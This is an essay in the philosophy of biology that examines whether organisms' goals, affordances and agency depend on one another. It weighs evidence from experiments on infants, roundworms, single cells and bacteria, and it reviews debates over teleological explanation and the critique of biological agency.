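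Definitions that depend on each other aren't always a problem. Suppose that *x* is 10 minus *y*, and *y* is *x* minus 2. Each number is defined in terms of the other, yet there is exactly one solution, *x* = 6 and *y* = 4. Now suppose instead that *x* is 10 minus *y*, and *y* is 10 minus *x*. The second definition only repeats the first, so any two numbers that add up to 10 will do.

A set of mutual definitions is harmless if, together with what we can observe, it picks out one set of things that jointly satisfies it. If almost anything would satisfy it, it is empty. On their own, the definitions of goals and affordances are close to empty. For example, we could say that a river has the goal of reaching the sea and that valleys afford it a way there. If we dam the river, the water rises until it spills over somewhere else, which even looks like persistence and plasticity. The river is surely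 just being pulled downhill rather than responding to affordances, but the definitions don't explain the difference.

For the bacterium, observation can partly take the place of the second equation. We can't test a proposed goal or its affordances separately, but we can test the two together. If the cell's goal is to reach sugar and rising concentrations are its opportunities, it should turn round when we reverse the gradient. If its goal is to get away from where it started and any open direction is an opportunity, it should keep going.

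Sometimes two pairs of goal and affordance fit an organism's behaviour equally well. For example, when *E. coli* swims towards a chemical that can't feed it, it would swim the same way whether its goal was the chemical or food. To choose between the pairs, we need information from outside the circle, such as what the cell needs to maintain itself or what its ancestors gained from this behaviour. The circle is therefore harmless only if the ecological account includes something from rival accounts.

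Defining goals without reference to affordances, as Walsh does in his short definition, also avoids the circle. His definition seems workable, which counts against the definitional reading. So if goals do depend on affordances, we would have to discover this by studying organisms. That would make the thesis more interesting, but also easier to refute.

### Do all the parts have to be there at once?

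Jaeger and colleagues describe the parts of their triads as "collectively impredicative", a term from logic. A definition is impredicative if it identifies something by referring to a collection that the thing belongs to. Some impredicative definitions are harmless. "The tallest person in the room" picks someone out by comparing her with a group that includes her, but she was already there before anyone described her. Others lead to contradictions. Bertrand Russell's example was the set of all sets that aren't members of themselves, which would be a member of itself if and only if it wasn't.

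Jaeger and colleagues extend impredicativity from definitions to processes. A group of processes is collectively impredicative if each one depends on the whole group, itself included, so that none could come first. The three processes in Hofmeyr's model of a cell fit this description because none can keep working unless all three are present at once.

This claim is about a working system and doesn't settle how the system began. Each half of a stone arch holds up the other, so neither could stand alone, but builders can still lay the stones one at a time on a wooden frame that they later remove. A new bacterium doesn't need such a frame because it inherits working versions of all three processes from its parent cell. The first cells may have had similar temporary support from their chemical surroundings.

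It is less clear that goals and affordances have to be present together, even in a working organism. Caged migratory birds hop and flutter in the direction they would otherwise fly. The cage doesn't afford migration, but the birds still seem to have migration as a goal. A defender of co-constitution can say they have this goal because they are the kind of animal that could respond to open sky. This is plausible, but it makes the goal depend on an ability, or on affordances that such birds meet elsewhere. The strong claim that every goal needs a present affordance for reaching it is false.

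The constitutive reading is therefore much better supported for affordances than for goals. An organism's traits, and often the goals it could have, partly constitute what its surroundings afford. The affordances it would respond to may also partly constitute a goal, but the goal can persist after every opportunity to reach it has gone.

The historical reading is harder to assess, though in one respect it is nearly true by definition. *Is Another kind of Biologization Possible?* says that before there were animals there was a physical world but no environment. Similarly, nothing could have been food before anything could eat it. Gibson would disagree if he thought the environment could offer things that no animal had yet taken up, but the disagreement would mostly be about the meaning of "affordance".

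Whether goals and agency began together is a more substantial question. Early in the history of life, some cells may have maintained themselves without being able to regulate what they did. If self-maintenance is enough for a goal, such cells had a goal before they were agents, and the historical reading is false. If goals require regulation, they had neither goals nor agency. Nobody has observed cells from that period, and even if somebody had, the answer would still depend on our account of goals.

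### Could entangled causes still be separable?

One of Walsh's arguments for treating organism and environment together doesn't rely on definitions. He says that a developing organism is a *nonseparable* system, meaning that all its components jointly cause each thing it does and we can't generally attribute particular effects to particular components. Buskell and Currie accept that development involves feedback, that many causes are needed together, and that a cause's effects can depend heavily on context. But they deny that this makes the causes impossible to separate.

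A rectangular field illustrates their point. If it is 20 metres long and 10 metres wide, its area is 200 square metres. It makes no sense to ask how many of those square metres are due to the length and how many to the width. But we can still work out the effect of changing the length, even though it depends on the width. Making the field a metre longer would add 10 square metres, or 30 if the field were 30 metres wide.

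Walsh's best reply is that the other parts of an organism change in response when we change one of them, whereas shortening a field doesn't make it wider. If a biologist disables a gene in an embryo, other genes sometimes take over its function and the embryo develops normally. When a system compensates like this, we can learn very little about what a component normally does from the visible effect of changing it.

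This makes experiments difficult, but it doesn't show that separation is impossible. A biologist can disable two genes at once, or measure the embryo before it can compensate. Buskell and Currie add that Walsh often appeals to modularity, the division of organisms into parts that can vary fairly independently, and that this is hard to reconcile with his holism.

Buskell and Currie also suggest that Walsh may be making a kind of argument that goes back to Kant, that organisms couldn't develop robustly or adapt unless they were agents that pursue goals by responding to affordances. Such an argument would support constitution more directly than causal complexity does. But it would have to rule out every other explanation of robustness and adaptation, and they don't think Walsh has ruled out an updated version of standard evolutionary theory.

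We can't tell whether agency, goals and affordances are co-constituted by checking whether their causal contributions can be separated. Anna and Ben would still be neighbours even if we used two microphones to measure exactly how much of the noise in their building comes from each of them.

### Does only the organism act?

Even researchers who insist on studying organism and environment together disagree about how equal the two are. McGann's *Convergently Emergent* (2020) describes how ecological psychologists and enactivists, who build on Varela's work, accuse each other of favouring one side. The enactivists say that ecological psychologists assume the world has structure before there is an agent to find it. The ecological psychologists reply that enactivists treat the agent as the only source of the world's meaning.

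Some ecological psychologists accept that an animal and its surroundings define each other, but hold that only the animal has agency. Someone crossing a room to reach the door steers around furniture that does nothing to avoid her. On this view, the system of animal and surroundings can't be an agent, because it isn't an animal.

Baedke reaches a similar conclusion without limiting agency to animals. Drawing on work by Fábregas-Tejeda, he argues that an organism acts on its environment from one place and in pursuit of goals, while the environment is a scattered collection of living and non-living things with no shared goal. The organism and its environment affect each other, but the relation is asymmetrical.

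I think this is right, and that the co-constitution thesis can accept it. Things can depend on each other without playing the same role. A debtor and a creditor each require the other, but only the debtor owes money. Likewise, agency could depend on affordances without affordances doing anything. The argument does count against the view that agency is a property of the whole system. A defender of the thesis should instead say that agency is a capacity that the organism has partly because of its relation to its surroundings.

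Some capacities belong to one thing but depend on another. A key has the capacity to open a particular door, but it loses that capacity if somebody changes the lock, even though the key itself stays the same.

Agency seems to survive the loss of some affordances. A bacterium moved from sugary water to pure water loses many opportunities, but it can still swim and is still an agent. A defender of co-constitution can reply that an agent needs some affordances but no particular ones, just as a creditor needs some debtor but no particular one. Pure water still affords swimming, and the danger of starving there is also an affordance, since affordances include dangers as well as opportunities. This reply protects the thesis but makes the dependence of agency on affordances very hard to test, because nobody is likely to find a living organism that has none.

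## What do experiments on living organisms show?

Biologists can change an organism's body, needs or metabolism and see what else changes, though they can't remove all its affordances. The stair and bumblebee studies compared bodies of different sizes but didn't vary goals. Experiments on babies, worms and single cells go further, although nobody designed them to test the co-constitution thesis.

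### Babies in new postures

Babies usually sit at about six months, crawl at eight or nine months and walk at about a year. Each new posture changes the ground's affordances for them. For example, a baby may be able to crawl down a slope that she can't yet walk down.

The developmental psychologist Adolph (2000) tested nine-month-olds at the edge of a gap in two postures. They were experienced at sitting, and when seated they accurately judged how far they could lean across the gap. Crawling was new to them, and when they crawled, the same babies repeatedly fell into gaps that were far too wide. Babies who have just learned to walk make similar mistakes. On a risky 36-degree slope, they held back when they started on their hands and knees but walked over the edge when they started on their feet, even on back-to-back trials.

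Kretch and Adolph (2012), in *Cliff or Step?*, used a drop-off of adjustable height to find out whether what babies learn as crawlers still helps them when they walk. Among one-year-old crawlers, the highest drop that a baby can manage ranges from 6 to 23 centimetres, and experienced crawlers judge their own limit to within about a centimetre. New walkers step over a 90-centimetre drop, which is higher than most of them are tall, on half of the trials. (An experimenter catches them.)

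A slope's affordances for a baby change as soon as she stands up, but her behaviour takes weeks to adjust. Similarly, the imaginary bacterium kept avoiding a toxin that could no longer hurt it.

Adolph argues that if babies avoided drops because they feared heights, or because they knew that air can't support them, they would avoid drops in every posture, and they didn't. The babies' goals probably didn't change with their posture, so her experiments support the claim that affordances depend on abilities, but not the claim that affordances depend on goals.

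The simplest explanation of the babies' behaviour is that in each new posture they have to relearn how what they see relates to what they can do. A defender of co-constitution can accept this, but it is awkward for anyone who identifies an affordance with what the surroundings currently mean to an organism. A new walker treats a 90-centimetre drop as somewhere to walk, although it affords only a fall.

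Learning to walk takes months, and a baby changes in many other ways during that time. Experimenters can change her body much faster by giving her a lead-weighted shoulder pack or slippery Teflon-soled shoes, both of which make it harder to walk down a slope. According to *The importance of motor skills for development*, a summary on the Nestlé Nutrition Institute's website, babies can take these changes into account when they judge what they can do. The slope and presumably the baby's goal stay the same, so this is cleaner evidence that affordances depend on the body, which Gibson's followers already accept.

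### Hungry worms at a barrier

The roundworm *C. elegans* can dry out and die if it enters a very concentrated solution. Ghosh, Sanders and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Architecture of Hunger-Dependent Multisensory Decision Making in C. elegans*, made worms choose between avoiding this danger and seeking food. They applied a ring of fructose solution, one centimetre across, to a dish. Outside the ring, they placed two drops of diacetyl, which the worms respond to as a food odour. They put ten worms inside the ring and counted how many had left after fifteen minutes. They ran at least five tests for each condition.

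| Worms | Fructose in the ring (moles per litre) | Food odour outside? | Share that left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed | 2 | No | About 30% |
| Fed | 2 | Yes | About 80% |
| Fed | 3 | Yes | Almost none |
| Without food for an hour | 3 | Yes | About 50% |

Fifteen minutes without food did not affect crossing, while five hours increased it further. Hungry and fed worms faced the same ring and odour, so their response must depend on something inside them. A defender of co-constitution could say that hunger makes reaching food a more important goal, and that this makes the way out of the ring more of an opportunity.

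A simpler explanation is that the worm turns back when its response to the barrier is stronger than its response to the odour, and that hunger changes their relative strength. Ghosh and colleagues found much of the mechanism by which hunger does this. A neuron called RIM releases tyramine, a chemical that makes the worm's sensor for concentrated solutions more sensitive. Hunger makes RIM less active, so the sensor responds less strongly to the barrier.

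Ghosh and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. When they silenced RIM in fed worms, about half left the ring, as if they had gone without food for an hour. When the team added tyramine to the dish, hungry worms stayed inside like fed ones. The team concludes that this pathway accounts for the whole effect of one hour without food, though other pathways contribute after five hours.

Silencing one of a fed worm's neurons doesn't make the worm need food more urgently, and giving a hungry worm tyramine doesn't remove its need for food. If an organism's goals come from what it needs to maintain itself, both treatments changed how the worms responded to the barrier without changing their goals. If we instead identify goals by behaviour, as Walsh does, both treatments changed how much weight the worms gave to reaching food. The experiment therefore supports a connection between goals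 and inviting affordances only on an account like Walsh's.

Even then, the effect of hunger looks like ordinary causation, because it takes time to appear and tyramine can block it.

In *Intestinal pathogens override hunger-driven decision-making via immune regulation of central serotonin signaling*, Lei, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a similar test with a glycerol barrier. Fasting again made worms more likely to cross, with the strongest effect after six hours. But fasting worms with an intestinal infection with the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* crossed about as rarely as well-fed worms. Infected worms approached the odour normally when there was no barrier and avoided the barrier normally when there was no odour, so the infection affected only their response to the two together.

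We can still explain this result without mentioning affordances, using a balance that depends on both hunger and infection. A threshold that depends on hunger alone isn't enough, because the infected worms had fasted too.

Lei and colleagues also found that fasting changes how worms detect food. In fasting or infected worms, a pair of neurons called ADF can sense the odour diacetyl directly, because these worms make a receptor that was undetectable in well-fed ones. In well-fed worms, ADF responds to diacetyl only when other neurons pass on a signal. This is a clear example of an organism's needs altering the environment it experiences, but the change is modest because well-fed worms can already smell diacetyl with other neurons. The change is also another causal process, in which signals from the gut switch on a gene in a nerve cell.

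### A cell with several ways to escape

*Stentor roeseli* is a single-celled, trumpet-shaped pond organism. It anchors itself to algae and uses its cilia, the tiny hairs around its wide end, to draw food into its mouth. In the early twentieth century, the American zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings described how it reacts to repeated irritation. It bends away, alters the movement of its cilia, contracts, and finally lets go and swims off.

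*Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (2021) contrasts Jennings with the physiologist Jacques Loeb, who explained the movements of such organisms as direct reactions to forces such as light and gravity. Jennings's observations were hard to explain this way because one kind of stimulus seemed to produce a series of different reactions. In 1967 two psychologists reported that they couldn't reproduce Jennings's results, but they had used a related species that readily swims away instead of staying anchored.

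Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019) repeated the work with the right species in *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote*. They squirted pulses of tiny plastic beads near the cells and made 57 video recordings. All 44 of the cells that let go had contracted first, and 30 of them had also bent or altered their cilia. In the 44 cases where a cell both contracted and gave one of these milder responses, the milder response came first 40 times. The cells strongly tended to follow this order, but it was not fixed, and few cells went through every step.

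They also found that a cell's decision to let go resembled a fair coin toss. Of the 44 cells that let go, 25 did so after their first contraction, and 9 of the remaining 19 after their second. The chance stayed at roughly a half however often the cell had already contracted. But this calculation leaves out the cells that never let go, one of which contracted twenty times after a single pulse. Taken together, the cells in the published list let go about once for every four contractions.

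The experiment gives some evidence of persistence and plasticity. If bending doesn't get the cell away from the beads, the cell does something else, which suggests it has a goal, such as escaping the irritation.

However, the stimulus may not have been constant. The liquid carrying the beads contained sodium azide, a poison, and Dexter and colleagues acknowledge that the cells may have been reacting to its accumulation over several pulses. They also timed the pulses by watching each cell rather than on a fixed schedule. A cell with a fixed response to each dose would produce much the same sequence if it bent at a low dose, contracted at a higher one and left at a still higher one. Learning is another possible explanation, although they argue that the sequence differs from both habituation and conditioning. If the coin-toss pattern is right, it also counts against learning at the last step,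 because the cell's chance of leaving didn't depend on how many times contracting had failed.

Dexter and colleagues didn't vary the cells' needs or what their surroundings offered, so the experiment doesn't show whether goals and affordances depend on each other. They suggest that the sequence may help a cell avoid giving up a good hunting ground. A biologist could test this by giving the same pulses to cells in water with plenty of prey and in water with little. If the cells in poor water let go sooner, the way they escape would depend on how much prey they would lose by leaving.

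### Steering by metabolism

Adler found that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can't use. This led most later researchers to assume that a bacterium's metabolism builds its steering machinery but doesn't influence how it steers from moment to moment.

Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, simulated a bacterium with no sensors. Inside it, a catalyst uses energy and raw material from the surroundings to make more of itself. The more catalyst the cell contains, the more often it tumbles, turning at random without going anywhere. A well-supplied cell therefore stays where it is, while a poorly supplied one keeps moving until it happens to find a better place.

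They ran the simulation with 100 cells at a time and changed what was in the surroundings:

- With one source of food, the cells gathered around it.
- With a second food available everywhere, they no longer gathered at the first, because they already had enough.
- With two sources, they gathered at both until a chemical prevented them from using one of the foods. They then stopped gathering there but continued to gather at the other.
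- When a poison appeared that slowed their metabolism, they moved away from it, though they had no means of detecting it directly.

In this model, whether a chemical attracts a cell depends on what the chemical does for the cell's metabolism, which is close to what we would expect from the co-constitution thesis. But Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo built this connection into the model, so it can only show that such a cell is possible. They also acknowledge that a simpler reaction, without a catalyst that makes more of itself, would have produced much of the same behaviour. That behaviour depends on one internal substance controlling tumbling, whether or not the substance belongs to a self-maintaining organisation. The cycle described by Jaeger and colleagues also requires cells to alter their own surroundings, which these cells can't do because the simulated food never runs out.

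There is laboratory evidence that some real bacteria steer partly in this way. Egbert and colleagues summarise experiments on *Azospirillum brasilense*, which is more strongly attracted to chemicals that better support its growth. It isn't attracted to chemicals that resemble its foods but that it can't metabolise. If researchers stop it from metabolising one attractant, it loses its attraction only to that chemical.

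The last result is particularly useful because the researchers changed little except what the chemical can do for the cell, and what the cell tends to reach changed too. The chemical was still there, and the bacterium could still swim towards other things. However, metabolism influences swimming through a process inside the cell, which somebody could in principle interrupt.

Evidence from *E. coli* is mixed. Adler had found that glycerol, which it metabolises, didn't attract it, but later researchers saw it swim towards glycerol. Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, cites evidence that *E. coli* and the bacterium *Rhodobacter sphaeroides* both have some steering that depends on metabolism and some that doesn't. In some situations in his simulations, simple cells with only one of the two kinds of steering failed to do what would have prolonged their survival.

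This variety is a problem for the thesis. If a chemical had to be useful to a cell to count as something the cell aims for, we shouldn't find cells that reliably pursue useless chemicals, but *E. coli* does. We could follow Fulda and say that such a cell's goal is really nourishment, but then the *Azospirillum* experiments show only that this species is better than *E. coli* at finding what it needs.

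The least supported part of the cycle is that surroundings change an organism's goals. Another observation is relevant here. Bacteria respond more strongly to a sugar if they have been growing on it, according to a review that Egbert and colleagues quote. So what their surroundings offered in the past affects what they now tend to reach. Whether their goals have changed, or they have only become better at pursuing nourishment, again depends on how we count goals.

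### What could such experiments establish?

To show that two things depend on each other, a researcher has to change each one and see whether the other changes. None of these studies does this for goals and affordances in a single species. The studies of babies show that abilities affect affordances, and the studies of worms show that hunger affects how an animal responds to an opportunity, but we can't combine these results to show that goals and affordances depend on each other in either species.

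Finding both effects in one species would establish mutual dependence, but ordinary causes acting in both directions could explain that dependence too. Even if researchers found no delay and no way to block the effects, a process too fast to detect might still connect the two. When a baby stands up and a slope immediately becomes too steep for her to walk down, we rely on the meaning of "too steep for her to walk down", rather than on timing, to conclude that no process came between the two.

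In the worm experiments, the number of worms that leave the ring is the main evidence both of how strongly the worms are pursuing food and of how inviting the way out is. Two things inferred from the same number will always seem to change together, even if neither depends on the other.

*Decisions at the Brink* (2016) describes a way around this problem. The researchers first found the highest drop-off each baby could get down in her usual posture, then recorded what she did at safe and risky drop-offs while her mother encouraged or discouraged her. The first measurement concerns what the drop-off affords the baby, and the second what she is inclined to do. A similar study could vary what a baby wants, for example by placing a favourite toy or a dull one at the bottom. On Gibson's view, the toy might affect how often she tried but not which drop-offs she could manage.

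### A result that would count against the thesis

The distinctive claim that most needs testing is that an organism's goals depend on the affordances of its surroundings. A three-step experiment on worms could test this.

1. A biologist takes worms of the same strain and divides them into two groups. Both groups get equal amounts of food and live with the same odour. In one group, following the odour always leads to food. In the other, it never does, and the food turns up elsewhere.
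2. After some time, she checks that the two groups are equally well fed and move equally well, so that the main difference between them is what following the odour has offered them.
3. She puts all the worms in a new dish with the odour at one end. She blocks the direct route and moves the source while they are on their way, to see how persistently and flexibly they pursue it.

If goals depend on affordances, the worms for which the odour led nowhere should pursue it less than the other group. If both groups pursued it equally, and the same was true of other cues, other species and much longer periods, then goals would stay the same however much affordances changed. This would refute the claim that the two affect each other over time, and would leave very little reason, apart from definitions, to think that affordances are part of what goals are.

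A defender of co-constitution could still say afterwards that the worms' real goal had been food all along, or that the odour still offered some other affordance. To make the test fair, she would have to specify the worms' goal beforehand, along with the change in the surroundings that should alter it.

The opposite result, in which the second group lost interest in the odour, would be less informative because it would be consistent with both the thesis and the simpler theory that worms learn which smells lead to food.

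## Are organisms' goals real, and does biology need them?

The experiment with two groups of worms assumes that worms have goals. But DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) argue in *Biological agency* that only humans and perhaps a few other animals with complex brains are agents, and that biologists gain nothing by extending the idea to other organisms.

In *The Ontology of Organismic Agency*, Desmond and Huneman distinguish two questions behind this disagreement. The first is whether organisms really have goals, as birds have wings, or whether people only describe them that way. The second is whether biologists could replace every explanation that mentions a goal with one that doesn't, and lose nothing. Walsh and Fulda hold that goals are real and that biologists can't do without them. Buskell and Currie suggest that goals are real but that natural selection explains them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett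 treats goals as part of a useful way of thinking about organisms. So do Desmond and Huneman, who add that we can't avoid thinking this way. DiFrisco and Gawne consider the concept of biological agency empty.

### What is a teleological explanation?

A teleological explanation explains something by what it is for. Moose eat mostly leaves and shoots, but they also eat water plants, which are rich in sodium. When a biologist says that a moose waded into a lake in order to get sodium, she means that it waded in because, in those circumstances, it had to do so to get sodium.

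Fulda gives the general form of such an explanation: a system *S* did φ in order to ψ in circumstances *C*, where φ is the means and ψ is the goal. The explanation is correct if ψ is one of *S*'s goals and φ was necessary for ψ in *C*. He uses "necessary" loosely, to include a means that was good enough or no worse than the alternatives. This relation is called hypothetical necessity, an idea that goes back to Aristotle. The moose, for example, has to enter the lake only on the hypothesis that it is going to get sodium.

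Two counterfactuals (claims about what would have happened if things had been different) belong to every explanation of this kind:

- **Different circumstances, different means.** If there had been a salt lick nearby and no lake, the moose would have gone to the salt lick.
- **Different goal, different means.** If the moose had wanted shelter from a storm, it would have gone into the trees.

Both hold only if other things are equal. A moose that has never come across the salt lick won't go there.

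Causal explanations support other counterfactuals. If *c* caused *e*, then *e* would not have happened without *c*. Suppose a shortage of sodium makes the moose crave salt, and the craving and the smell of the plants set it walking. This explains why the moose entered the lake rather than staying where it was. But it would explain this equally well if the plants contained no sodium. The teleological explanation includes the fact that the plants contain what the moose needs, so it explains why the moose did this rather than something else. It also implies that eating plants without sodium would have been a mistake.

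A physiologist could also predict that the moose would go to the salt lick, as we can predict a thermostat's response from its wiring diagram. But she would have to work out each route separately, whereas if we know the goal, we know what all the routes have in common. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* (Bourrat and Barron, 2026) describes explanations by goals as giving up detail for brevity. A full account of how the heart works would fill a book, but saying that the heart is for pumping blood takes only a few words.

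Bourrat and Barron reject the stronger claim that no causal account could replace explanations by goals, even in principle. They think Walsh showed only that these explanations are compatible with explanations by mechanisms. The moose example supports them, because it shows that the goal is informative but not that a complete physiology of the moose would fail to explain its movements.

### Goals that natural selection explains

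Moose have sensitive, gripping lips that they use to tell fresh shoots from twigs, bend branches and strip off leaves. Buskell and Currie use this example to compare two explanations. An orthodox evolutionary biologist would say that moose have such lips because the trait was heritable and helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Walsh would say that the lips and the forest together give an animal with goals the affordance of stripping leaves, and that we need both the goals and the affordances to explain the lips.

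Walsh calls organisms with goals "primitive", which in philosophy usually means that they explain other things but have no explanation themselves. Buskell and Currie doubt that he needs to treat them as primitive. A moose may have the goal of eating only the most succulent leaves, in the sense that it reliably finds and eats them. Natural selection can explain how moose came to behave this way, but that explanation doesn't show that they have no such goal.

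Desmond and Huneman briefly consider the view that goals are real but that biologists can do without them. They set it aside because of Ockham's razor, the principle that we shouldn't believe in more things than we need. But biologists can explain a goal by selection and still need the goal to explain what an organism does. Selection explains why moose seek sodium, and the fact that a particular moose was seeking sodium helps explain why it entered a lake.

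Selection explains behaviour less completely when organisms meet something new. As Desmond and Huneman point out, selection could only favour behaviour that worked in the surroundings of an organism's ancestors. In new surroundings, an organism may behave as before even when this harms it. For example, some insects lay their eggs on car bonnets, apparently because they mistake the bonnets for water. DiFrisco and Gawne take such cases to show that past selection set the insects' goal, since the insects are following a cue that used to lead to water.

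But an organism may also find a new behaviour that works. In the 1920s, people in Britain noticed that small birds called tits were pecking through the lids of milk bottles to drink the cream. Selection hadn't favoured opening bottles in any of their ancestors. It had presumably favoured exploring, pecking at bark and learning from rewards, which explains how tits could discover this. To explain why they kept opening bottles, we also have to mention the food inside. A theory of learning can include the food too, although there it is described as a reward rather than a goal.

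### Goals as a way of thinking

Dennett distinguished three stances, or ways of predicting what something will do. In the physical stance, we calculate its behavior from the laws of physics and the arrangement of its parts. In the design stance, we assume it will do what it is designed to do. In the intentional stance, we suppose it wants certain things and expect it to do whatever will get them. We could take the intentional stance towards the moose without knowing anything about its nerves.

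According to Bourrat and Barron, Dennett thinks we are entitled to take this stance because it helps us predict and explain, and taking it doesn't commit us to saying that the moose has intrinsic purposes. They find his later work with the biologist Michael Levin harder to interpret. In a 2020 essay, Dennett and Levin urged biologists to treat cells and tissues as agents, and their language sometimes suggests that the cells' goals are more than a useful supposition.

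In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha argues for a stricter condition, that it makes sense to treat an organism as an agent only if its traits evolved to serve a single overall goal. He calls this unity of purpose. Even within one animal, some genes can undermine this unity by destroying sperm that don't carry them, which helps those genes spread but can make the animal less fertile.

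Many biologists who study animal behaviour treat animals as if they were trying to maximise their inclusive fitness, a measure that counts their relatives' reproduction as well as their own. Desmond and Huneman say that these researchers regard such language as shorthand for explanations by natural selection, and so think they could do without it.

Desmond and Huneman think biologists can't give up seeing organisms as agents. They call this way of seeing a "demand of reason", meaning that anyone who acts for reasons can't avoid seeing goals in other living things. In their view, it is neither a shortcut for people who lack computing power nor a quirk that evolution left in the human brain.

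They support this by examining attempts to remove goals from science. Physicists can explain why heat spreads evenly through a gas by counting the possible arrangements of its molecules, without giving the gas a goal. Nobody has come close to explaining an animal's behaviour this way. The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposes that organisms minimise "free energy", which is roughly how much their surroundings surprise them. But he assumes this rather than deriving it from physics, so Desmond and Huneman regard minimising free energy as another purpose.

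These failures are only modest evidence that biologists will always need goals, and Desmond and Huneman claim only that they are good grounds for expecting it. Even if we can't help seeing goals in organisms, the goals may not be real. For example, two lines of equal length look unequal when one has arrowheads at its ends and the other has reversed arrowheads, even after we have measured them.

Desmond and Huneman also argue that whether a goal seems to cause behaviour depends on how specifically we describe the goal. If the moose's goal was to get sodium, it would have gone to a salt lick had there been no lake, but if its goal was to eat that particular clump of pondweed, it wouldn't have. They think a real power of the animal shouldn't depend on our choice of description. However, ordinary causes also seem to depend on description in this way. Whether a window would have survived can depend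 on whether we imagine removing "the stone" or "the stone thrown at noon", but we still accept that stones break windows.

### The case against biological agency

DiFrisco and Gawne criticise the view that agency is a capacity for self-determined, goal-directed activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They accept that organisms tend towards some outcomes and away from others. Their central claim is that this tendency is something to be explained, not an explanation, and that biologists already know how to explain it. Mechanisms explain how an organism produces the behaviour, and natural selection explains why it has those mechanisms. Humans and some other animals can also mentally represent goals. Beyond adaptations and mental goals, DiFrisco and Gawne see nothing common to yeast, ferns and mammals that the word "agency" could describe.

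They think persistence and plasticity are too easy to find. Animals and plants reach death from many starting points and in spite of many disturbances, yet dying isn't their goal. Most of them are also persistently in contact with the ground, which isn't their goal either. The first counterfactual helps rule out death as a goal. If a vet cures a sick moose, the moose doesn't look for another way to die. It will eventually die of something else, but not because it adjusted its behaviour after the first cause failed.

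A harder problem is that the same behaviour can fit many goals. Suppose a stem cell fails to develop into a specialised cell and dies. Was its goal to specialise, or to die? We can't ask a cell what it is trying to do, as we could a person. If we infer its goal from the outcome, our explanation is circular, because the behaviour we are explaining is also our evidence for the goal. DiFrisco and Gawne doubt that anyone can avoid this circularity without appealing to natural selection. But knowing what an organism needs to maintain itself can also help us identify its goals, as it does when *E. coli* swims towards a chemical it can't use.

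Their complaint that the agency view yields no testable predictions rests largely on the example of a healing wound. A biologist can test whether a signalling molecule helps wounds to heal by blocking it, but she can't remove an animal's agency and leave everything else in place. Attributing a goal of healing to the animal also doesn't help her predict when healing will go wrong, as it does in tumours. The complaint is strongest against Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024), who hold in *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* that "there is no life without agency", because something that every living thing has can't explain why one wound heals and another doesn't.

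DiFrisco and Gawne raise the same difficulty for the idea that an organism as a whole controls its parts. A biologist can't destroy, move or squeeze a whole yeast cell without also affecting its parts. If she changes something more specific, such as one protein, she is testing that protein's influence rather than the whole cell's.

DiFrisco and Gawne also object to describing simple organisms as making choices. When *E. coli* switches from glucose to lactose, they would say that the cell has two stable states and that conditions determine which one it is in. A liquid heated from below can also switch between patterns of flow, and they don't see how someone who calls the bacterium an agent because it switches states could avoid calling the liquid one too.

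Finally, DiFrisco and Gawne suggest why people so readily believe in agency. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animation of two triangles and a circle, and viewers described the shapes as chasing and helping one another. In later experiments, people who rejected statements such as "the Earth has an ozone layer in order to protect it from UV light" sometimes accepted them when they had to answer quickly. These results show that an impression of agency is weak evidence of agency, though they don't show that organisms aren't agents, as DiFrisco and Gawne acknowledge.

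### How good are the replies?

Part of the disagreement is about what "agency" means. In Quanta Magazine (2026), DiFrisco again described agency as a psychological concept, and warned that biologists who apply it to all life risk implying a hidden self-awareness. Moss (2024), in *Concepts of Agency*, reports that Okasha arranges concepts of agency on a scale. At one end, an agent is anything whose action has an internal source, and at the other, its action must express a prior intention. Walsh and Jaeger use a concept from the middle of this scale, on which behaviour can succeed or fail without expressing an intention, so they don't imply that bacteria are self-aware.

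Ball, in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, accuses DiFrisco and Gawne of a category error in treating agency as a rival to explanations by mechanism and selection. He says agency is a phenomenon that mechanisms produce and selection made possible. Chemists can describe how light splits water molecules in a leaf, but nobody concludes that photosynthesis isn't real. He grants that some defenders of agency have claimed more than this.

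Ball adds that we can predict very little from adaptation alone. We can predict that foxes chase hares, but not which way a hare will turn, or whether a hungry fox with cubs to look after will chase it. Whatever the fox does, somebody can call it adaptive. He thinks a theory of agency should explain how an animal sets its immediate goals, ranks them and resolves conflicts between them.

This answers the claim that agency isn't real better than it answers the demand for predictions. Ball agrees with DiFrisco and Gawne that agency needs explaining, and the theory he describes doesn't exist yet. Botanists can measure the oxygen a leaf gives off and block photosynthesis with a herbicide, but biologists have no agreed measure of agency and no way to switch it off. The researchers who studied hungry worms at a barrier did examine how an animal balances food against danger, but they explained their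 findings in terms of neurons and tyramine, without a theory of agency.

DiFrisco and Gawne go too far, though, in saying that talk of goals yields no testable predictions. They concede that it predicts an organism, unlike an ordinary object, will tend to avoid damage. It can also yield much more precise predictions. In 1978 the ecologist Gary Belovsky predicted the summer diet of moose on Isle Royale, an island in Lake Superior, by assuming that a moose eats whatever mixture of plants gives it the most energy, given how long it can feed, how much its stomach holds and how much sodium it needs. His prediction was close to what the moose ate, and closer than the one he got by assuming that they try to spend as little time as possible feeding. Ecologists have since disputed how much such a match proves, but the two proposed goals led to different predictions, and the moose's diet was evidence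 for one over the other.

DiFrisco and Gawne could accept this result, because the two goals came from evolutionary theory and Belovsky's model doesn't need a concept of agency. His work therefore supports the view that organisms have goals which selection explains, but not a form of agency that goes beyond mechanisms and selection.

Explanations that appeal to goals can also mislead. Bourrat and Barron give the example of worker honeybees, which biologists once thought existed to serve the queen. Further research showed that the workers collectively control her. Bourrat and Barron conclude that biologists should use goals to suggest hypotheses and then test them. The example counts to some extent against both sides. Assuming a goal misled researchers, but it could do so only because it implied something definite about bees that turned out to be false.

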